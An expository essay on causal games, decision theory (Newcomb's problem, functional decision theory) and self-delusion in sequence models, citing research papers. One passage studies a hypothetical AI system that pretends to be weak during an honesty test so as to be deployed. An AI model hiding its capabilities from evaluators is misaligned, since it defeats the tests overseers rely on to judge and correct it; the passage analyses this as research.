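With a single agent, such as the mouse on the ice, the effect of a change depends on whether the agent learns of it before settling on a rule. With several agents, it depends on which of them learn of the change in time, because what one agent should do depends on how the others have responded. In *Causality and Strategic Reasoning*, Fox (2024) gives the example of a disruption to one agent's production in a supply chain. The effect on the whole chain depends on whether the other agents know about the disruption and how they adapt. The question "What if we set X?" therefore has no definite answer until we specify which agents know about the change.

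Lewis Hammond, James Fox and colleagues designed causal games for such questions in *Reasoning about Causality in Games*. They started from Koller and Milch's multi-agent influence diagrams, in which each decision and utility node belongs to a particular agent, and required the arrows to be causal. If the game also has an equation for each variable, researchers can use it to answer all three of Pearl's kinds of question, about observations, interventions and counterfactuals.

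### A worker and a firm

The main example is a version of the economist Michael Spence's job-market game. A worker is either hard-working or lazy, with equal probability, and knows which before deciding whether to go to university. The firm sees only whether the worker went, then decides whether to hire. The central path of the graph is temperament → study → hiring.

A job is worth 5 to the worker. Studying lowers a hard worker's payoff by 1 and a lazy worker's by 2. The firm gains 3 by hiring a hard worker, loses 2 by hiring a lazy one, and loses 1 by rejecting a hard one. If the firm thinks an applicant is hard-working with probability m, hiring is worth 3m − 2(1 − m) and rejecting is worth −m, so it should hire when m is above one third.

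In a Nash equilibrium, no agent could do better by changing only its own policy. This game has three kinds:

- **Nobody studies.** The firm hires everyone who didn't study. It never meets a graduate, so it can have any rule for graduates. The worker's average utility is 5.
- **Some study.** Half of the hard workers study, and none of the lazy ones. The firm hires all graduates and 80 per cent of the others. The worker averages 4.
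- **Everybody studies.** The firm hires all graduates, and would hire at most 60 per cent of non-graduates if it met any. The worker averages 3.5.

In the second equilibrium, a third of the non-graduates are hard-working, so the firm does equally well whether or not it hires them. A hard worker also does equally well either way, getting 5 − 1 = 4 by studying and 0.8 × 5 = 4 by not studying. A lazy worker does better by not studying, which gives 4 rather than 3. The firm averages 0.5 in all three equilibria.

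### Forcing everyone to study

Suppose somebody forces every worker to go to university without the firm's knowledge. This is an object-level intervention, so the firm keeps its old hiring rule. The average cost of studying is 1.5. If the firm's rule is to hire all graduates, the worker averages 5 − 1.5 = 3.5. But if nobody studied before, the firm's rule for graduates could be anything. If it hires a fraction q of them, the worker averages 5q − 1.5, which can be anywhere from −1.5 to 3.5. (*Reasoning about Causality in Games* lists only the two ends of this range.)

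Now suppose the firm knows in advance that every worker will have to study. This is a mechanism intervention on the worker's decision rule, and the firm can adapt to it. A degree no longer indicates temperament, so the firm thinks each graduate is hard-working with probability one half and hires them all. The worker averages 3.5, regardless of what happened before.

The table adds a lottery that sends a random half of workers to university.

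| Worker's average utility | Nobody studied before | Some studied before | Everybody studied before |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 5 | 4 | 3.5 |
| All must study, firm unaware | −1.5 to 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| All must study, firm aware | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Lottery, firm unaware | 1.75 to 4.25 | 3.75 | 1.75 to 3.25 |
| Lottery, firm aware | 4.25 | 4.25 | 4.25 |

If the firm knows about the lottery, the result is always 4.25. This is worse for workers if nobody studied in the original equilibrium and better otherwise, so even the sign of the effect depends on that equilibrium.

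Observing, setting and imagining also give different answers, as they did for the house with the heater. Take the equilibrium in which some study. A worker we see at university is certainly hard-working and averages 4. A worker sent there without the firm's knowledge averages 3.5. A worker who stayed away is lazy with probability two thirds, so if that worker had studied instead, the average would have been 5 − 5/3, or about 3.33. (*Reasoning about Causality in Games* gives 3.5 as the only answer to this last question, apparently by mistake.)

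### Knowing about some changes but not others

In larger games, some agents may know about an intervention while others don't. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* lets each agent know about any subset of the interventions when it chooses its rule. It also proves that we can build every causal intervention from four operations: fixing a variable, fixing a mechanism, adding a variable and removing one.

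An agent can intervene on its own decision rule by publicly committing to it before the others choose. *Attaining Human's Desirable Outcomes in Human-AI Interaction via Structural Causal Games* (2024) interprets mechanism interventions on decision rules as policies that some agents set in advance and others observe.

The firm can gain from this by committing to hire all graduates and 61 per cent of non-graduates. A hard worker then gets 4 by studying and a lazy worker gets 3, while either gets 3.05 by not studying. Only the hard workers study, and the firm averages 0.89 instead of 0.5. This isn't a Nash equilibrium, because every non-graduate is now lazy and the firm would prefer to reject them all. The plan works only if workers believe the firm will keep its commitment.

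### Decision rules in a loop

Workers have no reason to study if the firm hires everyone, but both kinds of worker should study if it hires only graduates. The worker's decision rule therefore depends on the firm's. The firm's rule also depends on the worker's, because the worker's rule determines what the firm can infer about temperament from a degree. In the mechanised graph, arrows between the two rules form a loop, although the graph of temperament, study and hiring has none.

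Like the loop between the two shops, this one can have several solutions. A causal query then has a set of answers, one for each equilibrium. We can report the whole set or its highest and lowest values, check whether a claim is true in every equilibrium, or assign probabilities to the equilibria.

The set can be too wide to be useful. Suppose the university makes its course much harder for lazy workers, so that studying lowers their payoff by 6 instead of 2, and everyone knows this. "Everybody studies" is no longer an equilibrium, but there is a new one in which all the hard workers study, none of the lazy ones do, and the firm hires only graduates. Hard workers then get 4 and lazy ones 0, for an average of 2. The possible averages were 5, 4 and 3.5 before the change and are 5, 4 and 2 after it. Depending on which equilibrium we start from and which we end in, the effect on the workers'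 average payoff could range from a loss of 3 to a gain of 1.5.

The set can be narrowed by ruling out implausible equilibria. A trembling-hand perfect equilibrium, for example, has to be the limit of equilibria in which agents occasionally make mistakes. With the original costs, if hard and lazy workers are equally likely to choose wrongly, an unexpected choice gives the firm no information about temperament, so it hires the worker. This rules out the result of −1.5, because the firm would hire unexpected graduates. It also rules out "everybody studies", because workers could skip university and still get the job. But the definition doesn't require mistakes to be equally likely. If lazy workers are more than twice as likely to make them, the firm should reject anyone who does something unexpected, and both results remain trembling-hand perfect.

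We could also use what we know about the agents' current behavior. If nobody studies now, a harder course seems unlikely to make anyone start, since "nobody studies" is still an equilibrium. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* describes a principle for counterfactuals that keeps as much as possible of what we know about the agents' actual rules. However, it mostly uses a simpler principle, which solves the altered game from scratch and ignores which equilibrium the agents were in.

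*Equilibrium Causal Games* instead makes the choice part of the model by defining a game to include an equilibrium concept, what each agent knows, and a rule for selecting one equilibrium. After an intervention, the modeller solves the altered system, and the intervention is well defined if the solution is unique. This makes the assumption explicit, but someone still has to justify the selection rule.

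### Opponents who react to the intervention

An adversary may change plans in response to an intervention. *Bayesian Graphs of Intelligent Causation* (Ramiah, Smith and colleagues, 2024) models this without an equilibrium. It takes the point of view of one decision maker, the defender, who predicts how the adversary will react to each possible intervention.

In one example, a state expects an enemy agent to enter through one of three ports. It could add checks at port 1 that would catch anyone entering there. Let q be the probability that the agent heads for port 1, and p1 the current chance of catching the agent there. If the agent can't find out about the new checks, adding them raises the chance of capture by q(1 − p1), which is never negative.

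But suppose the agent finds out with probability k on reaching port 1, and then switches to a port where the chance of capture is p2. The change is now

q[k × p2 + (1 − k) − p1].

With q = 0.5, p1 = 0.6 and p2 = 0.2, the checks raise the chance of a capture by 20 percentage points if the agent never finds out, and lower it by 20 points if the agent always does. They backfire whenever k is above one half. (An agent who already knew these figures wouldn't have headed for port 1, so the example needs an agent who was misinformed or had some other reason to go there.)

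This result also depends on the defender's utility, which counts only captures. Ramiah and colleagues allow for an agent who gives up after hearing about the checks, but their formula gives that outcome no more value than letting the agent through. A state that mainly wanted to keep enemy agents out would value the checks more.

To predict the reaction, the defender needs to estimate what the adversary will learn, what it wants and what it is able to do. Ramiah and colleagues also make three assumptions:

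1. The adversary has the same causal graph in mind as the defender.
2. If two reactions are equally good for the adversary, it prefers the one that depends on less information.
3. The adversary responds to what the defender does, but doesn't try to trick the defender into doing something else.

They consider the last assumption almost automatic when the adversary moves last, but possibly "heroic" when the two sides act simultaneously or take turns. For instance, an adversary that expected another round might hide its ability to switch ports.

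### Agents who disagree about the game

Causal games normally assume that every agent knows the true game. *Graphical Models for Decision-Making* (2025) relaxes this with a causal Bayesian game, for settings where the causal structure itself is uncertain. Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward (2025), in *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs*, go further and let agents be wrong about the game and about one another's beliefs. ("MAID" is short for multi-agent influence diagram.)

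In their example, a person is testing an AI system for honesty. The system is highly capable with probability 0.1, and it can show its true level or pretend. The person can see the true level and wants to deploy the system only if it is honest. But the system believes that the person can't see its level and that the person wants to deploy only weak systems. Its utility is 1 if the person deploys it and −1 otherwise.

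The system therefore always acts weak, expecting a utility of 1. But in the 10 per cent of cases where it is highly capable, the person sees that it is pretending and doesn't deploy it. This lowers its overall average to 0.8, when being honest would have averaged 1. Foxabbott and colleagues point out that this outcome isn't a Nash equilibrium of either the real game or the one the system imagines.

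Their model records what each agent believes about the game, what it thinks the others believe, and so on. They prove that Nash equilibria exist in this model, but argue that these are often unrealistic when agents' beliefs don't come from a shared starting point. They propose cutting off the chain of beliefs at some depth and working back, finding the best response at each level. In the example, we would first find what the imagined person would do, then how the system would respond, and then how the real person would respond to the system. This avoids a loop, but the modeller has to decide where the chain stops.

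In *Causes and Strategies in Multiagent Systems*, Kerkhove, Alechina and Dastani (2025) avoid equilibria by leaving out utilities. They convert a structural causal model into a concurrent game structure, a map of possible states in which the agents' combined moves determine the next state. In their example, a car approaches an obstacle while the driver is distracted. A detector signals a driving assistant, which brakes. The signal and the braking are both causes of the car not crashing, because it would have crashed if either had been missing. If the driver had been alert and had also braked, neither the driver nor the assistant could have caused a crash alone, but the two together could have.

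Kerkhove and colleagues prove that a group's actions caused an outcome if and only if the group had a strategy that would have prevented it, provided that everyone else acted as the causal model prescribes. This result is useful for assigning responsibility, but it assumes that the others don't adapt. For example, the model keeps the driver distracted even when the assistant is switched off, although a driver who knew it was off might have paid more attention.

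### How much depends on the equilibrium?

A sceptic could object that the results in these examples come mostly from assuming an equilibrium, and that the causal graph contributes little. The case study in *Reasoning about Causality in Games* supports this objection. British home insurers charged existing customers more than new ones, and their regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, proposed to ban the practice. The model has two firms, the first with 60 per cent of customers. Across both firms, 72 per cent of customers are willing to switch, and switching costs them £38.

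Before the ban, each firm charges new customers £206, which just covers its costs, and existing customers £244. At these prices, customers who are willing to switch are indifferent between switching and staying. Depending on the equilibrium, 0, 28.8, 43.2 or 72 per cent of all customers switch. After the ban, the paper finds that the first firm charges £288 and the second £250, and that either 0 or 43.2 per cent of customers switch. Treating the equilibria as equally likely gives an average fall of 14.4 percentage points, which the paper presents as confirming the regulator's prediction that fewer people would switch. But the change ranges from a fall of 72 points to a rise of 43.2, depending on which equilibria occur before and after the ban.

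The prices after the ban don't seem to be an equilibrium of the model as described. If the first firm's customers leave when it charges £288, it could keep them by charging £287. If they stay, the second firm could raise its price from £250 to £295 without losing anyone. The paper's finding that the ban would leave customers about £29 worse off on average depends on these prices. The paper describes its equilibrium assumption as "not truly realistic" and the model as highly simplified.

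The objection is weaker for some interventions than for others. If somebody secretly forces workers to study, we only need to know the firm's current hiring rule, which we could estimate from its records. (If nobody has studied before, neither the records nor an equilibrium assumption tells us how the firm treats graduates.) If the firm knows that everyone must study, only the firm adapts, so we only need to assume that it responds sensibly to that requirement. With the harder course, both sides adapt, and we can't predict the result without assuming how they settle on new rules.

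Causal games also allow assumptions other than a Nash equilibrium, such as that agents settle for a nearly best policy. This is more realistic but usually widens the set of answers. To narrow it, we would need evidence from outside the graph about how these workers and firms responded to earlier changes.

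## Should an agent treat its own choice as an intervention?

In the job-market game, the firm treats a degree as evidence about a worker's temperament. A worker who is unsure of their own temperament could do the same. Hard-working people tend to study and to do well later, so the worker might go to university because studying would be a good sign. This seems to confuse a sign of success with a cause of it, but the graph does have an arrow from temperament to study.

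An agent that appears in its own causal graph can work out what would follow from an act in two ways. It can condition on the act, as an observer would, which makes the act evidence about its causes. Or it can apply do to the act, which cuts the arrows into the act and leaves only those to its effects. Evidential decision theory recommends the first method. Causal decision theory recommends the second, or something close to it, because it takes outcomes to depend on acts causally and not merely evidentially, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains. The two theories agree whenever an act is correlated only with its own effects, so philosophers test them on cases where it is also correlated with something else.

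### Newcomb's problem

The philosopher Robert Nozick published the best-known case in 1969. You face a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box. You can take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor who is right 99 per cent of the time has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if they expected you to take only that box, and left it empty otherwise.

Your choice doesn't cause the prediction, and the prediction doesn't cause your choice. The usual graph explains the predictor's success by a common cause, your disposition:

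disposition → choice → payoff
disposition → prediction → payoff

If you condition on your choice, the expected payoffs are

one box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000
both boxes: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000.

If you apply do to your choice, you delete the arrow from disposition to choice, so choosing tells you nothing about the prediction. Let p be the probability that the opaque box is full. Then

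one box: p × $1,000,000
both boxes: p × $1,000,000 + $1,000.

Taking both boxes is better by $1,000 whatever p is. With conditioning, taking one box has the higher expected payoff whenever the predictor is more than 50.05 per cent accurate, so the theories lead to different choices even if the predictor is far from perfect.

People who take one box usually leave as millionaires, unlike people who take both. Causal decision theorists reply that the predictor rewards irrationality. By the time you choose, the million is either in the box or not, and leaving the $1,000 behind can't change that.

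### The smoking lesion

The case that seems to count against conditioning has the same structure. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes a version in which smoking is harmless, but a lesion makes people love smoking and gives 99 per cent of those who have it a fatal cancer. Among people without the lesion, 1 per cent get the cancer. Smoking is worth $1,000 to you, and avoiding the cancer is worth $1,000,000.

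If everyone with the lesion smokes and nobody else does, conditioning gives $990,000 for refraining and $11,000 for smoking. Applying do favours smoking by $1,000. These are the numbers in Newcomb's problem, as Allan Gibbard and William Harper pointed out in 1978. But many people who would take one box think it would be silly to give up smoking here, because giving it up doesn't remove a lesion.

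The philosopher Ellery Eells defended conditioning by arguing that you already know your own inclination. The lesion affects smoking only by making you want to smoke:

lesion → desire → smoking

Noticing the desire blocks this path, so smoking gives you no further evidence about the lesion. You probably have the lesion whether or not you smoke. If you are certain you have it, smoking is worth $11,000 and refraining $10,000, so conditioning also favours smoking. This reply is called the tickle defence because the desire is like a tickle you can feel before you act. Eells used similar reasoning to recommend taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

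Yudkowsky and Soares reject evidential decision theory, but they also call the smoking lesion "badly confused" and recommend that philosophers abandon the example. They argue that it works only if the agent doesn't know what it wants, and that if everyone decided by conditioning, nobody would smoke and there would be no correlation.

They offer a better test, in which a perfectly accurate and honest predictor finds out whether your house has termites, which would cost you $1,000,000. The predictor sends you a letter asking for $1,000 only if exactly one of two things is true: there are no termites and you will pay, or there are termites and you won't. Once you receive the letter, you lose $1,000 conditional on paying and $1,000,000 conditional on refusing. If you decide by conditioning on your choice, you will therefore pay, although paying has no effect on whether you have termites.

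Knowing your own desires doesn't help this time. The letter is a collider, because the termites and your way of responding both influence whether it arrives, so receiving it makes the two dependent. If one house in ten has termites, people who would pay lose $100,900 on average, compared with $100,000 for people who would refuse. This case is a stronger objection to conditioning on acts than the smoking lesion.

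### Is deciding an intervention?

Glymour and Meek argued in *Conditioning and Intervening* (1994) that much of the dispute was misplaced. Both sides could follow the same rule of maximising expected utility conditional on what you do. According to a passage that Stern quotes in *Decision and Intervention*, the two sides disagree about causal processes, not norms. The causal theorist thinks that an intervention occurs when someone decides, and the evidential theorist thinks it doesn't.

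This makes the question partly empirical. Suppose you choose by tossing a coin after the prediction, and the predictor can't foresee the result. The toss cuts the link between your disposition and your choice, so even someone who conditions on their choice will prefer the result that gives them both boxes. But a predictor who is right about 99 per cent of ordinary deliberators has good evidence that deliberating does not usually cut this link.

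Pearl answers that it depends on the point of view. To an observer, a choice is an *act*, the result of the agent's beliefs and circumstances, which others can predict and learn from. While the agent is still deciding, each option is an *action* and is not yet evidence of anything. Pearl (2021), in *Causation and Decision Theory*, therefore writes each option as do(X = x) and tells a rational agent to choose the one with the highest expected utility. We normally give advice the same way. We would not advise anybody to stay healthy by avoiding doctors, even though people who visit doctors are more often ill than people who don't.

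Pearl's view explains why *do* is a natural tool for deliberation, but not why your choice should be free of the causes that an observer would see. The blog post *Intervenionist decision theory without interventions* makes this objection. Suppose your disposition fully determines your choice, and the predictor errs only because it sees your disposition imperfectly. Then nothing in the situation could change your choice without changing your disposition. No intervention is available in the technical sense, yet you still have a decision to make, as does a robot whose program determines what it will do. Random electrical noise in your muscles would count as an intervention, though you don't control it.

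The post also works through an objection from Stern. Suppose you give equal probability to two causal hypotheses. On the first, you have a 90 per cent chance of intervening and a 90 per cent chance of a good outcome. On the second, both chances are 10 per cent. On either hypothesis, intervening has no effect on the outcome. But finding that you have intervened raises the probability of the first hypothesis to 0.9, and so raises the probability of a good outcome from 0.5 to

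0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

If you intervene for this reason, you are relying on a spurious correlation, which is the mistake that do was supposed to prevent.

The remedy, which goes back to David Lewis and Brian Skyrms, is to calculate expected utility separately under each causal hypothesis and average the results, weighted by the probabilities you assigned before considering the act. In Newcomb's problem, the hypotheses are that the box is full and that it is empty. Taking both boxes pays $1,000 more under each, so the calculation gives causal decision theory's usual answer without the do-operator. The post concludes that interventions are redundant in decision theory. However, we still need causal knowledge to choose the hypotheses, because they have to describe things the act can't affect. Hitchcock's *Conditioning, intervening, and decision* takes a more favourable view of the interventionist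 approach and extends it.

### Can you predict a choice that you are still making?

You can condition on an act only if it has a probability above zero. Some philosophers deny that you can give probabilities to your own options while you deliberate. Wolfgang Spohn proposed the principle "no probabilities for acts" in 1977, and Isaac Levi later defended it under the slogan "deliberation crowds out prediction". Spohn explains in *Reversing 30 years of discussion* (2012) that, under this principle, your act has no parents in a causal graph, exactly as if you had applied do to it. An arrow into the act would require probabilities for the act given its causes.

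The main argument for the principle is that your belief about what you will do comes from your intention, so it can't help you form that intention. Such a belief can also do harm. In an example from Yudkowsky and Soares, you can take either $1 or $100. Very rarely, a cosmic ray hits someone's brain and makes them do the opposite of what they would have done, and they then need a $1,000 check-up. If you are almost sure that you will take the $1, taking the $100 would be a sign that a ray had hit you. You therefore expect to lose $900 if you take the $100, so you take the $1. This confirms your belief but leaves you $99 worse off than if you had chosen the $100.

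The principle is hard to accept in full, though, because people know more about themselves than about anyone else, and can confidently predict that they will brush their teeth tonight. Someone who has decided to check the fridge for their glasses if the glasses aren't in the office can also work out how likely they are to open the fridge. Spohn accepts both points, and in a later theory allows a complete model of your situation to include probabilities for all your acts. But the part of the model that determines the best act leaves out the probability of the act you are now choosing.

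This compromise seems right. You can be 99 per cent sure that you will take one box and still compare the options, as long as you don't use that probability in the comparison. But the compromise leaves open how to use outside evidence about the choice. In *An Interventionist's Guide to Exotic Choice*, Stern examines decisions in which the agent has evidence about the outcome of its choice, and argues that causal decision theorists need a new way of updating on it.

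### A decision that causes the prediction

Spohn had recommended taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem since 1976, but in 2012 he argued that causal decision theorists should take only one. He distinguishes the decision, a state of mind, from the act that carries it out, and calls a graph with a node for each a reflexive decision graph.

Spohn introduces the idea with Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A scientist offers you $10,000 if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin at noon tomorrow. The toxin would make you ill for a few hours. A brain scan at midnight will determine whether you have the intention, and you will get the money even if you don't drink. If you leave the decision until noon, you will have no reason to drink, because the scan will be over. But suppose you decide before midnight and refuse to reconsider:

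decision → scan → reward
decision → drinking → illness

Deciding now to drink causes both the reward and the illness, and $10,000 is worth a few bad hours. All the arrows run forwards in time, so a causal decision theorist can accept this reasoning.

Spohn treats Newcomb's problem in the same way. If you decided before the predictor made the prediction, your decision is a common cause of the prediction and your choice. Deciding to take one box makes it likely that the box is full. If we remove the decision node to get an ordinary decision graph, we have to draw an arrow from the choice to the earlier prediction. This arrow represents their common cause, the decision, and not backward causation.

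Eells had drawn a different graph, in which some earlier factor influences both the prediction and the decision. In that graph, deciding has no effect on the prediction, so you should take both boxes. For a causal decision theorist, then, the answer depends on whether the predictor detects your decision or only something that came before it. Spohn makes a similar distinction for smokers. If a gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke, you may as well smoke. But if the desire causes cancer by some route other than smoking, you would do better not to have the desire, and so not to smoke.

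The weak point, as Spohn admits, is that most people would hear about the boxes only after the prediction. Spohn suggests that when you deliberate, you may discover that you were committed to taking one box all along, much as you believed there were no polar bears in Africa before you thought about it. This may describe some people, but it doesn't help someone who finds no such commitment, since they can't create one in the past. The toxin puzzle avoids this problem because you hear about the offer before the scan. *Unboxing the Concepts in Newcomb's Paradox*, a reply to Spohn, also recommends taking one box, but does so by adding non-causal knowledge to a causal model.

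### Choosing what a procedure outputs

Yudkowsky and Soares's functional decision theory does not require an early decision. It treats your choice as the output of a fixed procedure, and a good predictor has an accurate model of that procedure. They compare the procedure and the model to two calculators on opposite sides of the world, both adding 6288 and 1048. If both work properly, both will display 7336, although neither affects the other.

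Their graph has a node for the procedure's output, with arrows to both your choice and the prediction. They apply the do-operator to this node instead of to the choice. Setting it to "one box" makes the opaque box 99 per cent likely to be full, so the expected payoffs are again $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both. In the smoking lesion, no arrow leads from the procedure's output to cancer, so the theory recommends smoking. Gibbard and Harper had argued that nobody could consistently take one box and smoke.

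One argument for treating the cases differently should appeal to causal decision theorists too. Suppose someone offers you two binding contracts. The first commits you to taking one box and takes effect before the prediction. The second commits you to not smoking and takes effect before any cancer develops. A causal decision theorist would sign the first, because it makes the million more likely, and refuse the second. Under functional decision theory, you should act as if you had signed the first contract, even if no one offered it.

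This advice is hardest to accept if both boxes are transparent. The predictor now puts in the million if it predicts that you would take only that box on seeing it full. Under functional decision theory, you should still leave the $1,000 when you can see the million. People who follow the theory average about $990,000, while people who would take both boxes average $11,000, because they usually find the second box empty. But someone who sees a full box and leaves the $1,000 gets nothing in return. The two sides agree on these facts but disagree about whether to judge a choice by what it causes now or by how well people who follow the rule behind it do.

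### Which node does each theory set?

An early forum post, *Decision theory*, noted that Pearl's graphs leave open several ways for an agent to represent its own choice. *Intervention*, a textbook chapter, traces the differences between decision theories to where they locate the choice. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* makes this idea precise with mechanised graphs. In Newcomb's problem, the agent's decision rule influences both its choice and the predictor's response.

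The paper compares six theories, which differ in whether the agent conditions on its choice or intervenes on it with the do-operator, and in whether that choice is an act or a decision rule. Theories in which the agent chooses a rule are "updateless", meaning that the agent ignores what it has observed when evaluating the rule. Functional theories also use a different notion of causation, under which changing a procedure changes every copy of it.

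Suppose you play a game against an exact copy of yourself. If you both cooperate, you each get $1,000,000, and if you both defect, you each get $1,000. If only one of you defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing.

| Theory | Calculation | Opaque box | Transparent boxes | Exact copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential | condition on the act | one | both | cooperate |
| Causal | set the act | both | both | defect |
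| Updateful functional | set the act, with logical effects | one | both | cooperate |
| Updateless evidential | condition on the rule | one | one | cooperate |
| Updateless causal | set the rule | one | one | defect |
| Functional | set the rule, with logical effects | one | one | cooperate |

If the agent sets its rule instead of its act, ordinary causation is enough to justify taking one box. The more unusual notion changes the answer only when the agent plays against its copy. Physically changing the agent's own rule would not change the copy's, so the agent should defect under updateless causal decision theory.

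### Can anyone intervene on an algorithm's output?

A procedure's output for a given input is a mathematical fact. If your procedure outputs "one box", supposing that it outputs "both" is like supposing that 6288 + 1048 is not 7336. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that nobody has a satisfactory theory of such suppositions, and call this the main drawback of their approach, functional decision theory. They consider the difficulty technical, because mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false. But those mathematicians don't know whether the conjecture is false, whereas an agent using functional decision theory may be almost certain what it will do and still has to suppose otherwise.

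A physical change can sometimes affect both you and your copy, as functional decision theory requires. Suppose you are both programs compiled from the same source file. Editing your compiled program changes only what you do, while editing the source file before anyone compiles it changes both of you. But editing the source file replaces your procedure with another one, rather than making the same procedure give a different output. It also requires a shared file, which would not exist if two civilisations had independently invented the same procedure.

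The objection is therefore strongest as a question about evidence. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* says that we could in principle learn what causal decision theory needs to know by randomly assigning acts to people facing the same problem, as long as the predictor can't foresee the assignments. For updateless causal decision theory, we would assign decision rules instead. Nobody has explained, even in principle, what experiment would reveal the effects of a logical intervention. The paper suggests conditioning on the decision rule instead, which requires only records of similar agents. This seems to give different advice only in questionable cases such as the smoking lesion. An agent that conditions on its rule would also refuse to pay when it receives the termite letter, because people with a rule of paying lose $900 more on average.

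Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar complaint about causal decision theory. If the predictor is perfect, applying do to your act means imagining that the predictor gets this one case wrong, which can't happen either. This is a fair reply, but do(choice) at least describes a possible experiment, since somebody could grab your hand and make you take a box. The experiment would show what happens to people who are forced to take a box, and you would still have to decide whether that result applies to you.

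### When a model mistakes its own output for evidence

Critics of the *do*-operator say it ignores real evidence in Newcomb's problem. The opposite mistake is to find evidence where there is none. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) shows how this happens in sequence models, such as language models, which predict the next item in a series from the items before it.

Two boxes contain a prize and a frog, and each box is equally likely to hold the prize. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. Suppose we train a model on records of which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not on what the expert knew. The graph behind the records is

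location → box opened → contents
location → contents.

The model learns two true facts about the expert. The expert opens each box half the time, and always finds the prize.

Now the model has to choose for itself. It imitates the expert by picking a box at random, say box 1. If it then conditions on this choice, it predicts the prize with certainty, because the expert opened box 1 only when the prize was there. It would have been just as certain about box 2. In fact the chance is one half. Treating its own choice as an intervention gives the right answer:

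P(prize | box 1) = 1
P(prize | do(box 1)) = 0.5.

Ortega and colleagues call this self-delusion. Unlike Newcomb's problem, it leaves little room for philosophical dispute. The location of the prize influenced the expert's choice but doesn't influence the model's, so conditioning on the model's choice relies on a causal arrow that no longer exists.

The mistake can persist even when the model gets feedback from the real world. In another example, the model imitates an expert who plays a slot machine with five arms. The best arm pays out 75 per cent of the time and the others 25 per cent. The expert pulls the best arm 60 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent. The model initially assigns each arm a probability of 0.2 of being the best.

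Suppose the model pulls arm 3 and wins nothing. The probability that arm 3 is best should fall to about 0.08. But if the model also treats its own pull as something the expert did, the pull multiplies the odds of arm 3 over any other arm by six, while the failure divides them by only three. The probability therefore rises to 0.33, and each further failure doubles the odds again.

Ortega and colleagues show three runs of 20 pulls for each method. In one run with conditioning, the model pulled the same wrong arm 19 times and won only five times. In another, it settled mostly on a different wrong arm, and in the third it found the best one. When the model treated its past pulls as interventions, it tried more arms early on and was mostly pulling the best arm by the end of all three runs. These six runs only illustrate the effect that the calculation explains.

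The same thing can happen in conversation. Ortega and colleagues imagine a fast-food assistant telling a customer that cheeseburgers are on the menu. The customer corrects it, saying that the menu has tacos. The assistant agrees, but when the customer asks again, it goes back to cheeseburgers because it treats its own earlier sentence as information about the menu. If developers train the next model on text like this, they will reinforce the error.

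Asking a model for a good result can also mislead it. Suppose the records cover easy and hard tasks, and we ask the model to act as experts did when they scored highly. High scores come mostly from easy tasks, so the model will act as though its task is easy. Ortega and colleagues point out that choosing a goal is an action and reveals nothing about the task.

### Teaching a model which words are its own

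The remedy is to learn from the effects of one's actions, but not from the fact of having chosen them. Ortega and colleagues describe a way to train a model to do this. In what they call factual teaching, the training penalty depends on how well the model predicted the environment's actual response. In counterfactual teaching, the model predicts what an expert who knows the hidden facts would do, then takes an action of its own. The expert shows what they would have done at that point, and the penalty depends on how much probability the model gave to the expert's action, not on the action the model took.

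In the box example, when the model picks box 1 at random, the expert would have picked box 2 half the time. The model therefore learns that its own picks are not evidence of where the prize is. In longer tasks, a model trained this way behaves as if it guesses the hidden facts from what it has observed, then does what the expert would do if the guess were right.

The method needs an expert who can respond during training, because recordings are generally not enough. If the model picks a different action from the one in the recording, we don't know what would have happened next. We can't switch to another recording that begins with the model's action, because the hidden facts may have been different in that one. More recordings of the same kind don't solve this, and in 2021 Ortega and colleagues left it as an open problem. They expected many practical tasks to be largely unaffected. If the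 model can see where the prize is, or can quickly work it out, conditioning and intervening give the same or nearly the same predictions.

A later paper, *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024), argues that a model able to predict an expert usually does not make an equally capable agent. It extends the problem from hidden facts about the task to the player's identity. A model trained on chess games by players of all levels correctly learns that a weak move is evidence of a weak player, who will probably make more weak moves. If the model then makes a weak move in its own game, it may continue as a weak player would, even though it can also predict a grandmaster's moves.

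## What happens when a prediction changes what it predicts?

Many forecasters publish their predictions and people act on them, whereas the predictor in Newcomb's problem keeps the prediction secret until you have chosen. If a newspaper predicts a run on a bank, depositors may hurry to withdraw their savings and cause the run. The causal graph then has an arrow from the forecast to the event. A forecaster who wants to be right also has to match the forecast to the event, so each depends on the other. Like the loop between the two shops, this loop can have one solution, many or none.

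### Forecasts that stay correct

Let p be the probability that a forecaster announces, and f(p) the event's actual probability after people react to the announcement. The forecast is correct if f(p) = p, which means that p is a fixed point of f.

Suppose depositors stay calm if the announced probability of a bank run is below 0.5, and panic otherwise. The actual probability of a run is 0.1 if they stay calm and 0.9 if they panic. There are two correct forecasts, 0.1 and 0.9, and the forecaster's choice between them largely decides whether there is a run.

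Suppose a forecaster announces the probability of a traffic jam. If the forecast is below 0.5, drivers crowd onto the road and the actual probability of a jam is 0.9. If the forecast is 0.5 or more, they stay away and the actual probability is 0.1. No public forecast is therefore correct. A private forecast can still be correct because it doesn't affect the drivers.

The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that this kind of influence made accurate economic forecasting impossible. Grunberg and Modigliani, who were interested in prices, replied in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954) that a correct public forecast must exist if f is continuous, meaning that its graph has no jumps. Herbert Simon reached the same conclusion in a separate paper that year, on elections where polls sway voters.

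*Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) explains the proof with a drawing of a square, with p along the bottom and f(p) up the side. The correct forecasts are the points where the curve meets the diagonal. At p = 0 the curve can't be below the diagonal, and at p = 1 it can't be above it, so an unbroken curve has to meet the diagonal somewhere. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends the result to forecasts of several probabilities at once.

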